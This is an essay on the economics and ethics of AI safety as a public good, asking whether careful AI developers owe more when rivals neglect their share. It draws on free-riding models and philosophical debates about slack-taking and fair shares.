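# Whether Safety-Focused AI Developers Must Supply the Safety Goods Their Rivals Neglect

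## What safety goods are and why competing developers undersupply them

A *safety good* is anything that lowers AI risk for people beyond the developer that pays for it. Examples include research that anyone can read, tests that any developer can run, outside organisations that examine models, and support for a law that binds the whole industry. The handful of companies that train the most capable AI models and compete to sell them, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all spend money on safety. Some of that money mainly protects their own customers, but some also pays for safety goods, which protect people who have never dealt with the company.

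AI developers that contribute little to safety goods still benefit from what others supply. This report uses *careful developer* for an AI company that does, or says it wants to do, more for safety than its rivals, without judging whether any real company deserves the name. The moral question is whether a careful developer owes more when its rivals neglect their part of the work. Philosophers have debated much the same question about states and greenhouse gas emissions. For AI, the answer depends partly on economics. Economic theory predicts a good deal of neglect, and one company can make up for another's neglect in only some kinds of safety work.

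### Which safety work is a public good

Economists call something a *public good* if it is non-rival and non-excludable. Non-rival means one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Non-excludable means it is impractical to stop people who haven't paid from benefiting. A stable climate is both, a sandwich is neither, and a paywalled journal is non-rival but excludable.

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, argue that the safety of AI systems is both non-excludable and non-rival. People who have never paid for a chatbot still benefit when one refuses to help someone plan political violence, and there is no limit to how many can benefit. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, point out that some inputs to safety, such as computing power, research money and specialist staff, are rival and excludable,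 while the knowledge that safety research produces is often neither.

Research fits the definition best, but only once it is published, because a company can keep an unpublished finding to itself. Shared tests and tools come close, because copying them costs almost nothing, but somebody has to maintain them. An *external evaluator*, meaning an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims, sells a rival service, because staff who spend a month on one company's model can't spend that month on another's. But everyone else also faces less risk if the evaluator catches a problem. Regulation is similar, in that enforcement uses up money and scarce expertise, but a good law also protects the customers of firms that lobbied against it.

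Safety work and capability work overlap. Blomquist and colleagues think that monitoring tools, testing protocols and incident-response plans are fairly easy to separate from work that makes models more powerful, but that alignment research (getting models to do what their developers intend) and reliability improvements are not. Better methods for interpreting a model's inner workings might improve oversight and also help someone build a riskier system, so a developer that publishes them may help its rivals do either. The overlap also lets a developer that wants credit for safety relabel ordinary product research as safety work.

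### Why the market supplies too little

Competition gives AI developers a reason to provide some safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented claims as fact. Customers notice hallucination and it slows adoption, so a firm that fixed it would win business. The same is true of most accidents that happen often and harm the user. The incentive fails for rare catastrophes, because after years without one, customers cannot tell whether a developer took good precautions or was lucky.

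It also fails when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate images made without the subjects' consent, which harm the people depicted rather than the developer or the paying user. Firms have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace to a source, as many potential AI harms are. Liability law could in principle make developers pay for such harms, but it is unclear how well existing law would do so when responsibility is shared among the model's developer, the company that built an application on it and the user.

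Safety research has two further problems, both familiar from the economics of research. The first is *spillover*. Ideas leak to competitors, so the firm that pays for a discovery captures only part of its value. The second is that the cost is fixed and comes up front. A firm pays the same for a breakthrough whether it serves a million customers or a hundred million, so when competition divides the market, each firm has less output over which to recover the expense. Trout expects the damage to be worst for exploratory work, such as attempts to design AI systems that are safe by construction. Firms have kept refining techniques that also improve their products, such as training on human feedback. Even there, Chan and colleagues see a temptation to free-ride (to enjoy a shared good while leaving its cost to others), because the data that makes models less harmful is often extremely expensive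 to collect.

Competition also discourages caution, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival developers, soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) explains that agreement among the leaders may not be enough, because each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. It models two firms whose capabilities can outgrow a safety threshold that rises at its own steady pace. The further the leading firm gets above the threshold, the greater the chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Even purely selfish firms in this model therefore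 have some reason to hold back, though they would race under fewer conditions if they also counted society's losses.

The theory that developers underinvest in safety is stronger than the evidence of how much they do so. Trout cites a survey of machine learning experts in which 70% wanted more priority for safety research, press reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems. Trout also works for an AI insurer and recommends compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in finding underinvestment, though he is candid about the weak points in his case. The nearest empirical research, on whether competition makes firms spend less on pollution control, has produced contradictory results. It seems safe to say that the market undersupplies protection against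 rare, severe harms to outsiders, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### Sums, best shots and weakest links

If the gap is real, whether a careful developer can fill it depends on how separate contributions combine. In the standard theory of public goods, the amount everyone gets is their sum. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out two other possibilities: the amount can equal the largest single contribution (a *best-shot good*) or the smallest (a *weakest-link good*).

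Blomquist and colleagues give examples from AI. Standards for assessing safety are roughly additive, since they improve as more organisations contribute to them. A new technique for formally verifying software (proving mathematically that it behaves as specified) is a best-shot good, because once one group has found it, a second discovery adds nothing. Basic safety monitoring wherever people develop AI is a weakest-link good, because unsafe development in one place can endanger people everywhere.

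Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models what self-interested parties would do in each case. Two parties depend on one system. Party *i* gains *v*ᵢ if the system works and pays *c*ᵢ for each unit of its effort *x*ᵢ. The system works with probability *P*(*F*), where *F* is the sum of the two efforts, the larger of them or the smaller. *P*(*F*) rises with *F*, but by less and less.

In the additive case each party wants total effort to rise until the last unit is worth no more to it than it costs. Say that point comes at 60 units for the careful developer and 20 for its rival. Once the careful developer has supplied 60, the rival already has three times what it would have paid for, and it supplies nothing. Varian's general result is just as stark: the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does everything and the others free-ride. The total is still too low, because the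 contributor ignores what its effort is worth to the rest. The wrong party may even be doing the work, if the rival could do it more cheaply but cares less. On this model a careful developer ends up carrying its rivals with no moral duty in the picture at all, simply because it cares more. (The model assumes that each unit from one side displaces a unit from the other, an effect called *crowding out*, and real companies may not behave so neatly.)

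Varian finds the same pattern for best-shot goods, while Hirshleifer, using a different model, finds that they are more underprovided than additive goods. Weakest-link goods are less underprovided, because anyone who shirks lowers their own protection along with everyone else's and so gains nothing by leaving the job to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this on people who contributed in sequence and found that free-riding was lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods.

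That is less reassuring for AI than it sounds, because AI developers differ and their number has grown. In Varian's weakest-link case, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone, and any effort beyond that level is wasted. When parties differ in their costs, adding more of them makes the system less reliable, since each newcomer might be the new weakest link.

Hirshleifer's own illustration was an island called Anarchia, where each resident builds a stretch of dyke along their own shore and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. But Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a cautious resident can stay dry whatever the neighbours do by building a dyke around all of their own land, including the inland side. On Brooks's square island with two owners, this takes three lengths of dyke instead of two, so it costs half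 as much again. In a rough AI equivalent, a developer that can't stop a rival's model from helping hackers can pay to fix the software they would attack. Bengio and colleagues class measures of this sort as *societal resilience*. Such measures reduce the weakest-link problem without removing it, because some harms can't be defended against in this way.

The kind of good affects what a careful developer can supply to its rivals. It can publish a method for catching dangerous requests, and every rival can use it the next day. But it can't install that method in a rival's product or secure a rival's *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. Doubling its own security budget doesn't make the rival's weights any harder to steal. The most it can do from outside is make the safeguard easy to adopt, or find some way to get the rival to adopt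 it.

### Fair shares and slack

A hypothetical case can introduce the few terms that the moral argument needs. Suppose a shared safety programme, such as a set of public tests for dangerous capabilities, needs 90 units of work. Three developers have a duty to contribute and are equally able to, so each has a *fair share* of 30 units, the amount it would have to contribute if everyone with a duty to contribute did so. If two of them contribute nothing, the result is *partial compliance*, in which some agents do their duty and others who could do theirs do not. The 60 missing units are the *slack*. If the third developer does more than 30 units, it is *slack-taking*, and if it does all 90, it has taken up all of the slack.

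The example uses equal shares only for convenience. Shares could instead follow revenue or the amount of risk each company creates, and who owes a share is also open to dispute. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government match developers' spending on safety research, partly to pay its own fair share. If a government joined the example as a fourth equal contributor, each share would drop to 22.5 units, even if no one had neglected theirs.

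The example also depends on the work being additive. If the 90 units were 30 units of security at each of three companies, the third developer could put 90 units into its own security without reducing the shortfall at the other two. For a best-shot good, the units make little sense because only one party needs to do the work, so a fair share has to mean a share of the cost.

The question about slack is whether a rival's neglect gives a developer a reason to do more for everyone, and it is easily confused with the question of whether that neglect excuses weaker safeguards on the developer's own products. Bengio and colleagues report that some companies describe the risk they will tolerate in terms of *marginal risk*, the risk a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A company that reasons this way might conclude that its own product needs weaker safeguards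 because a rival has already released something dangerous. A developer could consistently accept both arguments or reject both, so answering one question doesn't settle the other.

There are three main answers to the question about slack. The most demanding is that the careful developer should make up the shortfall, at least while the burden on it stays reasonable, because the people at risk need the protection whoever should have provided it. A second view is that it owes only its 30 units, and that the two companies that failed to supply the missing 60 are still responsible for them. A third is that neglect does add to the careful developer's duties, but that the added duty is to try to make its rivals contribute, through public pressure, agreements or law.

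## The case for making up what others leave undone

The best-known argument for covering other people's shortfalls is in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which the philosopher Peter Singer wrote in response to a refugee crisis. By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had left at least nine million people from East Bengal destitute. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had so far given about £65 million. Singer asked what people in rich countries owed the refugees when almost everyone else was giving little or nothing.

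Singer starts from the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning should wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than a life. Singer thinks it absurd to suppose that the passer-by has less of a duty to help if several other people are just as close, have noticed the child and are doing nothing.

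### Why £5 is not enough

Singer takes seriously one argument for stopping at a fair share. If everyone as well off as me gave £5, the relief fund could look after all the refugees. I have no reason to give more than they do, so I owe only £5.

Singer accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion. The £5 figure is based on everyone giving, so it follows only that I would owe no more than £5 if everyone gave £5. In fact most people won't. Some refugees will still lack food after I give my £5, and a sixth pound will do them as much good as the fifth did.

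The duty also shrinks when others do more. Singer argues that anyone who knows that others have given, or can expect them to, owes correspondingly less. People who all gave as much as they could would therefore give the relief fund more than it could use, making some of their sacrifice pointless, only if they gave at about the same time without expecting one another's gifts. In the same way, a developer that sees a rival publish a good test for dangerous capabilities has no duty to build the same test.

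### Unfair and still binding

Even people who accept all this tend to feel that the conscientious giver has a grievance. L. Jonathan Cohen, Liam Murphy and David Miller, the main defenders of stopping at a fair share, emphasize that feeling. The philosopher Anja Karnein agrees that the giver has a grievance but denies that it changes the duty, which can be unfair to the person who bears it and still bind her. On Karnein's view, what a rescuer owes a drowning child is separate from her relationship to the other rescuers. If they walk off, she has a complaint against them but not against the child, who did nothing to her and still needs pulling out.

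Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory* illustrates this with ten children drowning in a pond and ten adults on the shore, each able to save all ten. Suppose nine of the adults leave, or a falling tree cuts them off from the water. Either way, the tenth adult seems to have the same duty to save all ten children. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can agree because they treat other people's neglect as one more fact about which results are still possible and what achieving them would take. Deontologists, who think that other things matter too and that people may refuse very large sacrifices, can also agree, provided the sacrifice required of the tenth adult stays reasonable.

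Miller objects that the nine who left, unlike trees, are moral agents who remain responsible for their failure, and that it would be wrong to pass the burden to someone who complied. Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply that a wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't normally excuse others from helping the victims. In their example, ten people need treatment for rabies. Someone deliberately infected five of them using a sick dog, and the other five came across an infected dog by chance. All ten deserve an equal chance of timely treatment, even though only five are victims of a crime.

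Murphy objects that the duty to help belongs collectively to everyone in a position to help, and that each person owes only a fair share of it. Kugelberg and Stemplowska accept that the duty can be divided, but ask why this should happen only once. If five of the ten adults leave, the remaining five can divide the work again and owe two rescues each. Anyone who refuses to divide it again has to say when shares become final. If one adult arrives at 10.05 and another twenty seconds later, any choice of moment looks arbitrary, as it would in an industry that new companies keep joining.

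They add a second argument, which seems weaker. Suppose one adult saves all ten children with no detectable sacrifice. If shares were fixed, the other nine adults would each still owe a rescue, even though no child is left to save. It is more natural to think that their duties have lapsed, in which case what a person owes depends partly on what remains to be done. But someone could accept that a share shrinks when others do more and still deny that it grows when others do less. On that view, a fair share is the most a person can owe, and the example gives no reason to reject that limit.

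A ceiling would allow the tenth adult in the original pond case to save one child and go home. That is hard to accept, so those who make the charge of being counterintuitive are open to it themselves. Kugelberg and Stemplowska concede that a duty to take up slack makes things somewhat better for the people who shirk and worse for those who don't. They think we may have to accept this when some people won't do their part.

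### The wrong done to the other rescuer

In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley (2023) agrees with Cohen, Murphy and Miller that it is unfair for anyone to end up doing more than their share. But while they blame the moral principle that demands the extra work, Finley blames the people who made that work necessary, calling them *burden dumpers*.

Suppose two children are drowning and two adults could easily save one each. One adult notices that the other could just about manage both, and does nothing. The other saves both children. Finley says the idle adult has committed two wrongs. The child he should have saved has what Finley calls a deontic complaint, because he failed in his duty to her. The other rescuer has a fairness complaint, because his culpable failure left her to do more than her share. Both complaints stand even though both children lived. This is Finley's answer to the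 worry that slack-taking lets shirkers off the hook, since a shirker must also answer to whoever does his share for him.

In Finley's account four things settle how many people a rescuer must save:

- her own relevant abilities, such as how well she swims;
- the scope of the need;
- the total cost she can reasonably be required to bear;
- the portion of the need that others can be expected to meet.

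Finley separates two senses of "expect" so that the last item doesn't excuse a lazy person who expects the conscientious people around him to rescue everybody. We expect people to do their share in the sense that they ought to, and we also expect them to do whatever we predict they will do. A person's own share depends on what the others *ought* to do, so he can't reduce it by counting on their generosity. Predictions matter when some people are clearly going to shirk, because the others then face a larger need and must do more. The shirker remains responsible for his whole share, so two people can be responsible for the same rescue.

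In a harder case from Finley, three children are drowning, and a strong swimmer could save two as easily as a weaker swimmer could save one. The strong swimmer saves nobody. The weaker swimmer saves two with tremendous effort, and the third child drowns. The weaker swimmer has wronged no one, because she could do no more. The strong swimmer has wronged the child who drowned and also the second child, whom he should have saved and who survived only because of the weaker swimmer's extra effort. But if the weaker swimmer had stopped after one child, both adults would have wronged both of the remaining children. One person's neglect can thus give another a duty she would not otherwise have had, and put her in the wrong if she fails to meet it. A careful developer in that position could resent this, and Finley would agree that it has cause.

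### When no single shirker made a difference

Finley's account faces a puzzle when more than one person shirks. Six children are drowning, and three adults are equally good swimmers. Each adult can easily save two children and none can save more than three, so a fair share is two each. One adult saves two, sees that the other two adults, Smith and Jones, don't intend to save any, and saves a third. By then it is too late to save the other three children.

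The rescuer seems to have a complaint against both Smith and Jones for the extra rescue, but each can reply that their own failure to help added nothing to her load. If Jones had helped and Smith had not, Jones and the rescuer would have had to save three children each, and she saved three anyway. The same is true if Smith had helped and Jones had not. Together they imposed an extra rescue on her, although neither could have prevented it alone.

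Finley finds an answer in the philosopher Alvin Goldman's work on voting. A single vote almost never decides an election, which makes it hard to explain how an individual voter is responsible for the result. Goldman's *vector* account compares causes to forces acting on a moving object. A force in the direction of movement contributes to the movement, an opposing force resists it, and some forces do neither. A vote for the winner contributes to the victory even if the winner would have won without it. By the same reasoning, Smith's refusal and Jones's refusal both push towards overloading the rescuer. If Jones had helped, Jones's force would have pointed the other way, even though the rescuer would still have saved three children. (Finley admits in a note that forces alone don't explain why one vote in a landslide counts towards something as all-or-nothing as winning. Finley's remedy is to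 look for some smaller group of the winner's votes in which that vote would have been necessary.)

People can contribute to a bad result without being blameworthy. Nobody would blame a voter who marked the wrong name because of an unforeseeable muscle spasm. Finley therefore adds a condition from David Brink and Dana Nelkin, who argue that people are blameworthy only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. A person must have been able to recognise what was right and to act on it, and circumstances such as coercion or duress may excuse them.

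Jones might argue that Smith's refusal left no opportunity to lighten the rescuer's load. Finley tests this excuse on a case of poisoning, in which the antidote has two ingredients and each is useless without the other. Smith has one and won't give it up because he likes its colour. Jones rushes over with the other and pleads with Smith, but the victim dies. Jones is blameless because of this willingness to help, not because Jones was powerless. If neither of them were willing to hand over an ingredient, Jones would be just as powerless but would seem as much to blame as Smith. At the pond, Jones could have shown the same willingness by saving some children, but didn't.

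The poison case is a good argument that Jones is to blame for something. It less clearly shows that Jones wronged *the rescuer*, since a person can be callous without adding to anyone's work. But Smith and Jones together plainly added to her work. If each could be excused by pointing to the other, she would have a grievance but nobody to blame, and the more people shirked, the easier it would be to avoid responsibility. Finley's conclusion seems better than accepting those results.

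The condition about fair opportunity also matters for companies. A start-up with no staff capable of safety research is not shifting a burden onto others. A large developer might claim that competition left it no choice, but a careful developer that had done its own share in the same market would have good reason to doubt that.

### Work that can be passed on, and work that can't

In the pond cases, everyone has the same task. With most duties to help, people have some choice about whom to help and how, so it is harder to say whom a shirker has burdened.

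Finley's example is the rescue of migrants at sea. In 2013 a boat carrying around five hundred people from Libya caught fire and sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa, and more than three hundred died. Italy used its navy for a search and rescue programme, Mare Nostrum, which reportedly saved some two hundred thousand people in the year it operated. Because of the cost, Italy asked the rest of the European Union to help. The EU's border agency replaced Mare Nostrum with Operation Triton, and critics complained that the new programme concentrated on border control.

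Finley imagines a case in which France does nothing and Italy complains. France might answer that it was free to choose where to help, and would have helped Bulgaria with migrants crossing by land from Turkey. Finley replies by pooling all the rescue work that needs doing anywhere. If Italy would have less to do if everyone did a fair share of the total, Italy has a complaint against every country that is not doing its share. If France then starts helping Bulgaria, Italy no longer has a complaint against France, even though Italy has as much to do as before.

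This suits AI developers fairly well, because they too can choose among many kinds of contribution. A company that publishes a lot of safety research and leaves the public tests to others has not dumped a burden on them, as long as its contributions add up to its share. But to accuse a rival of burden dumping, a developer would need a common measure for research, tests, support for external evaluators and lobbying for good laws, and companies could disagree about that measure indefinitely.

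Some duties can't be dumped on others. Finley points out that nobody should vote twice because a neighbour stayed at home. A developer's duty to secure its own model weights is similar, since a rival can't perform it for the developer. Bad security wrongs the people it endangers, but the only extra work it can leave a rival is defending the public against a stolen model.

*Filling Collective Duty Gaps* raises a more basic doubt. It argues that we can sensibly talk of taking on burdens that others should have borne only within a group that can itself make decisions, such as a state or a corporation. Applying the idea to a loose collection such as "polluters" or "the affluent" is, on this view, a category error, and members who must do a lot simply have demanding duties of their own. "AI developers" looks like another loose collection. If so, a careful developer's duty would not necessarily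 be lighter, but its complaint against rivals might be undermined, because there would be no shared task with shares to neglect. The pond case makes that hard to believe. The three strangers on the shore cannot make decisions as a group, yet it still seems obvious that Smith and Jones each left the third to do work that was properly theirs.

### Whether the duty rewards shirking

Defenders of slack-taking have more trouble with its likely effects on behaviour. Cohen worried that if everyone knows conscientious people will make up any shortfall, even someone inclined to contribute may feel free to hold back. Finley replies that a person who holds back still does wrong, whoever makes up the difference, but does not address whether people will be tempted to do so in practice. Kugelberg and Stemplowska mention that discouraging noncompliance might have better results in the long run, but do not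 develop the point.

Singer answered a similar worry, that private charity lets governments escape their responsibilities. He thought the reverse more plausible, because a government that sees nobody giving will assume that its citizens don't care. In any case, a person who refuses to give is allowing suffering he could prevent, so he must show that his refusal will bring about government action. A developer that held back a useful test in the hope that rivals would then build one would likewise have to show that holding it back would lead them to do so.

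Chahboun, in *Perverse Incentives in Justice Theory*, sharpens the worry by comparing taking up others' slack to the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash. Similarly, if willing contributors have a known duty to cover for the rest, an unwilling one does best to refuse early and irreversibly. A developer might, for example, close its testing team before talks on a shared programme begin. The incentive to refuse early encourages hasty decisions based on poor information, and if too many parties refuse, the rest can't cover the gap. Chahboun concludes that the duty is practicable in fewer situations than people have assumed, and doubts that it can be an enforceable duty of justice.

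Making up for what rivals neglect can give them an incentive to do less. This is a real drawback, though it depends on the facts. A rival that would have contributed nothing anyway has not responded to any incentive. Rivals would also have less reason to commit to doing nothing if they expected to have to make up later for what they left to others.

### How much slack

Nobody in this debate thinks the duty is unlimited. Singer proposes two limits. Under the strong principle, which he believes, people should keep giving until giving more would cause them and their dependants as much suffering as it relieved. Under a more moderate version, they may stop when giving more would mean giving up anything morally significant. Singer later judged the moderate version too weak because it makes the duty too easy to avoid.

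Even the strong principle has a practical limit. Singer notes that a country that gave away 40% of its national product might slow its economy so much that it gave less in total than if it had given 25%. A developer can similarly argue that if it spent so much covering for its rivals that it could no longer compete, it would be unable to contribute in the future. This reasoning is valid, but a company could also use it to justify putting commercial growth ahead of safety spending year after year. Singer's point justifies holding back only as much as is needed to give more later.

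The main disagreement is over whether unfairness by itself limits what someone can be required to do. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, imagines that Jane and John come upon two drowning children and each ought to save one, at a small sacrifice. John refuses. If no one could ever be required to do more than their fair share, Jane would be permitted to let the second child drown, which Horton finds highly counterintuitive. Horton still thinks fairness matters, though objections based on it are usually stronger in some situations than in others. Jane's objection is very weak because a child's life easily outweighs the small extra sacrifice. It would get stronger as that sacrifice grew, and at some point it could be decisive even if the benefit to others was still great. Bajaj (2019), in *The weight of fairness*, defends a similar position, on which people weigh the value of fairness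 against the value of taking up the slack.

Karnein, by contrast, holds that this unfairness doesn't reduce what the rescuer must do at all, and Finley is inclined to agree. On this view, the unfairness counts against the people who shirked, for instance when deciding what compensation they owe to whoever covered for them.

Both sides can accept that some sacrifices are too great to demand of anyone. They disagree only about whether a rescuer who would have to make a smaller sacrifice if a tree had blocked the others' way might be excused from it if the others had simply left. On Horton's view, whether a child gets help could depend on why the other adults are missing, which is awkward. Karnein and Finley avoid that result, but they rely on a debt that the shirkers may never honor. If they never do, the rescuer bears the whole burden for good, and the only relief she could get is an allowance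 like Horton's. That matters more for a task that goes on for years, with the same parties shirking each time, than for a rescue that is over in minutes. For grave risks to outsiders, Karnein's position still seems better, since the outsiders are even less to blame for the shortfall than the careful developer is.

### What a slack-taker could claim

In the earlier example, a testing programme needs 90 units of work, three equally able developers each have a fair share of 30, and two contribute nothing. Singer's strong principle would require the third to do all 90 units, unless that meant sacrificing something as important as the protection the programme provides.

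Suppose instead that 60 units is the most the careful developer can reasonably be required to do. It does 60, leaving 30 undone. The people who go without that protection have a complaint against the two rivals but not against the careful developer. The careful developer also has a complaint, about the 30 units it did beyond its share. Each rival could argue, as Jones did, that if it alone had contributed its 30 units, the programme would have been complete but the careful developer would still have had to do 60. On Finley's account that is no defence, and both rivals are answerable for the extra work. Horton might let the careful developer stop short of 60 if the extra work was burdensome enough.

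Finley and Karnein don't offer a formula for how much the careful developer could claim back. Kugelberg and Stemplowska suggest measuring the losses from noncompliance against what would have happened if everyone had complied, and by that measure the developer is 30 units worse off. As its two rivals are equally at fault, 15 units from each seems a natural settlement, which they could provide in money or by doing more than their share of the next programme. That would settle the debt between the developers but not what the rivals owe to the people who went unprotected. Kugelberg and Stemplowska also warn that knowing who shirked doesn't show that pursuing them for compensation is the best thing to do. The developer might reasonably decide that its rivals should spend the money on the missing 30 units first.

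The claim also depends on the extra work having been a real burden. The adult who saved ten children without detectable sacrifice is owed no compensation. Likewise, a developer whose safety work attracts customers and recruits has already recovered part of the cost, so it can't fairly ask its rivals to cover all of it.

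## The case for owing only a fair share

A developer that does 60 units of work when its fair share is 30 may have a good claim against the two rivals that did nothing. Defenders of fair shares think it never owed the extra 30 units. Liam Murphy objects to moral principles that ask more of people who comply because others don't. David Miller argues that a neglected duty still belongs to whoever neglected it. L. Jonathan Cohen worries that if everyone knew of a duty to cover for others, more people would hold back. Murphy and Miller are mainly concerned with how contributors should divide the work, while Cohen also worries about the people who need help, who lose out if contributions fall.

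### Beneficence as a shared project

Many philosophers reject Singer's strong principle because it asks too much. Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, dismisses that complaint as little more than a defence of the status quo. Any moral theory can be very demanding in bad enough circumstances. A parent with a chronically ill child and no health insurance may have to take whichever job pays most, and someone ordered to cooperate with a murderous regime may have to flee or die. Murphy thinks the real problem is that a principle like Singer's makes unfair demands on the people who comply with it, because they must do their own share and much of everyone else's too.

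Murphy therefore proposes a *compliance condition* for "agent-neutral" principles, which give everybody the same aim, such as helping people in need. Such a principle must not require more of a person as she comes to expect less compliance from others. When some people don't comply, it must require no more of her than it would if everyone complied "from now on" and the rest of her situation stayed the same.

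*Against Collective Consequentialism* (DiGiovanni 2012) turns the idea of a fair share into a procedure. An agent first estimates how well off she would be if everyone did what beneficence requires. Then, in the actual world, she does whatever helps others most without leaving herself worse off than that.

Murphy's condition limits how much a person must sacrifice but leaves open what the sacrifice should be for. Chappell (2008), in *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities*, makes this point in reply to a reader's example. Two doses of a medicine will make Bob sick but protect him from a serious disease, while one dose will only make him sick. If you and I each owe Bob a dose and you won't give yours, I plainly shouldn't give him just mine. Murphy can agree, because I can make some other sacrifice of equal weight.

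Murphy limits what each person owes because he thinks beneficence is a project shared by everyone in a position to help. Each of them owes a part of it. Someone who doesn't do her part has failed in her duty, but her part doesn't become mine. The duty not to harm people falls on each person separately, so I must not injure you however many others do. Since Murphy proposes the limit only for beneficence, a developer couldn't use it to reduce its duty not to harm people with its own products.

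The compliance condition can unexpectedly require a developer to supply more than its share of the work. In the testing programme that needs 90 units of work from three developers, suppose each unit costs $1 million, so that a fair share is $30 million. If the careful developer has already built tests for its own models that would supply 20 of the missing units, and publishing them costs nothing, it has to publish them because its sacrifice is still $30 million.

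Competition can have the opposite effect. If all three companies contributed, none would gain an edge, but if two don't, they can use the money they save to win the careful developer's customers. If the careful developer loses $10 million in profit that way, it reaches its limit on DiGiovanni's version of the test after only 20 units, so its rivals' neglect has reduced what it owes. This is awkward for a view that is supposed to hold people to their fair shares.

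Kugelberg and Stemplowska take Murphy to fix everyone's share at one moment, but the words "from now on" suggest that shares can change over time. Suppose the careful developer does its 30 units in the first year and its rivals do nothing, leaving 60 undone. If the programme needs another 90 units in the second year, 150 units now need doing, and each company would do 50 under full compliance from that point. The careful developer's limit has risen from 30 to 50 because its rivals did nothing the year before.

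### When the other rescuer refuses

Murphy's view has the most trouble with a case in which Jane and John find two drowning children and John refuses to save either. Horton reports that Murphy accepts the compliance condition's implication that Jane need save only one. According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska, though, Murphy also thinks the principle may not apply to some special emergencies, but insists that it applies to recurring ones. This exception makes the view easier to accept, but it needs a justification. If Jane should save the second child because he will otherwise die and she can easily prevent it, the same reason applies to a child she finds in the pond next week.

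DiGiovanni suggests another way Murphy could soften the result. Jane has already ruined her shoes by wading in. If she loses nothing more by saving the second child, she is no worse off than she would have been had John helped, so under the condition, morality can require the rescue. But DiGiovanni then supposes that Jane is holding the first child in her right arm and must plunge her left arm into the water to pull out the second, ruining an expensive watch. John's help would have spared the watch, so under the condition she may leave the child to drown.

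If "from now on" is read literally, what Jane owes the second child also depends on how far John has walked away, which is hard to believe. While John stands on the bank refusing to help, full compliance from that moment would mean that he saves the second child, so the condition excuses Jane. Once he is too far away to get back in time, full compliance would leave both children to Jane, and the condition would no longer excuse her.

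Another of Chappell's readers raises the case of ordinary Germans during the Holocaust. Had everyone complied with morality, there would have been no Holocaust, so the sacrifice needed from ordinary citizens would have been negligible. Yet most people think those citizens owed at least some sacrifice to help prevent it. Similarly, if the danger comes from a rival's careless releases, the careful developer might have had nothing to do under full compliance. Murphy could perhaps avoid this problem by treating the rival's carelessness as a fixed part of the situation, but would then have to explain why the rival's failure to contribute isn't fixed as well.

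The philosopher Tim Mulgan objects that Murphy makes duties depend on the wrong facts. In an example DiGiovanni discusses, an affluent woman called Mary wants to know how much to give to famine relief. Her fair share is 2,500 times larger if 2,500 million people are starving than if one million are, and 2,500 times smaller if there are 2,500 million possible donors than if there are one million, with the other number fixed in each case. Yet neither number changes how much good her money will do. DiGiovanni points out that this objection works only if we already assume that fairness is irrelevant, which Murphy denies. Still, the objection shows how much a contributor has to know, since a developer can't calculate its share of a testing programme until it knows how many other companies and governments owe one.

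### Unfair to whom?

Although Murphy's case is about fairness, Murphy denies that a duty to take up slack is unfair in the standard sense, because it applies equally to everyone, including those who have so far done nothing. Horton answers with the example of a prisoner who agrees to do a month's extra work in return for extra rations. The prisoner does the work, but the warden then demands another month of it before handing over the rations. The warden can't make this fair by treating every other prisoner the same way. Likewise, Horton argues, fairness requires everyone who *should* contribute to a common task to bear part of its burden, and a principle that puts the whole burden on those who *do* contribute is unfair to them even if it applies to everyone.

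Horton seems right about this. But even if the demand is unfair, it may still be a genuine obligation, as Karnein thinks. In *Objectionable Obligations*, Moreau (2024) asks more generally whether a person can have a moral obligation and also a moral complaint about having it.

The argument so far is only about fairness among contributors, but Chappell points out that shirking is also unfair to the people who need help. When others shirk, either a contributor gives slightly more than they should have had to, or people in need suffer far more than they should have had to. If it is unfair for the contributor to make up for other people's failings, it is much more unfair for the needy to suffer for them. An impartial and benevolent spectator would obviously choose the small extra contribution.

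The philosopher Michael Ridge goes further and would divide the burden of noncompliance fairly between the remaining rescuers and the victims. Finley objects that victims have a claim to help and no duty to provide it, so it's unclear why they should bear a share of the burden when some rescuers default. Miller, in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, objects that fairness determines how much of the group's duty each member has, and isn't a goal to pursue after people default.

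Chappell's argument requires that somebody will bear a burden, that the victims' burden is much greater, and that the extra contribution is small. It doesn't depend on Ridge's division, but it gets weaker as the extra contribution grows.

### Duties that stay with the defaulter

Murphy could reply to Chappell that the needy do suffer an injustice, but that the shirkers inflict it. Miller develops this thought in detail, arguing that a passer-by who can easily save a drowning child has a duty of justice to do so, which means that the child has a right to rescue and that other people may enforce it. For example, if I can't swim, and a strong swimmer sits watching a bather drown, I may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea.

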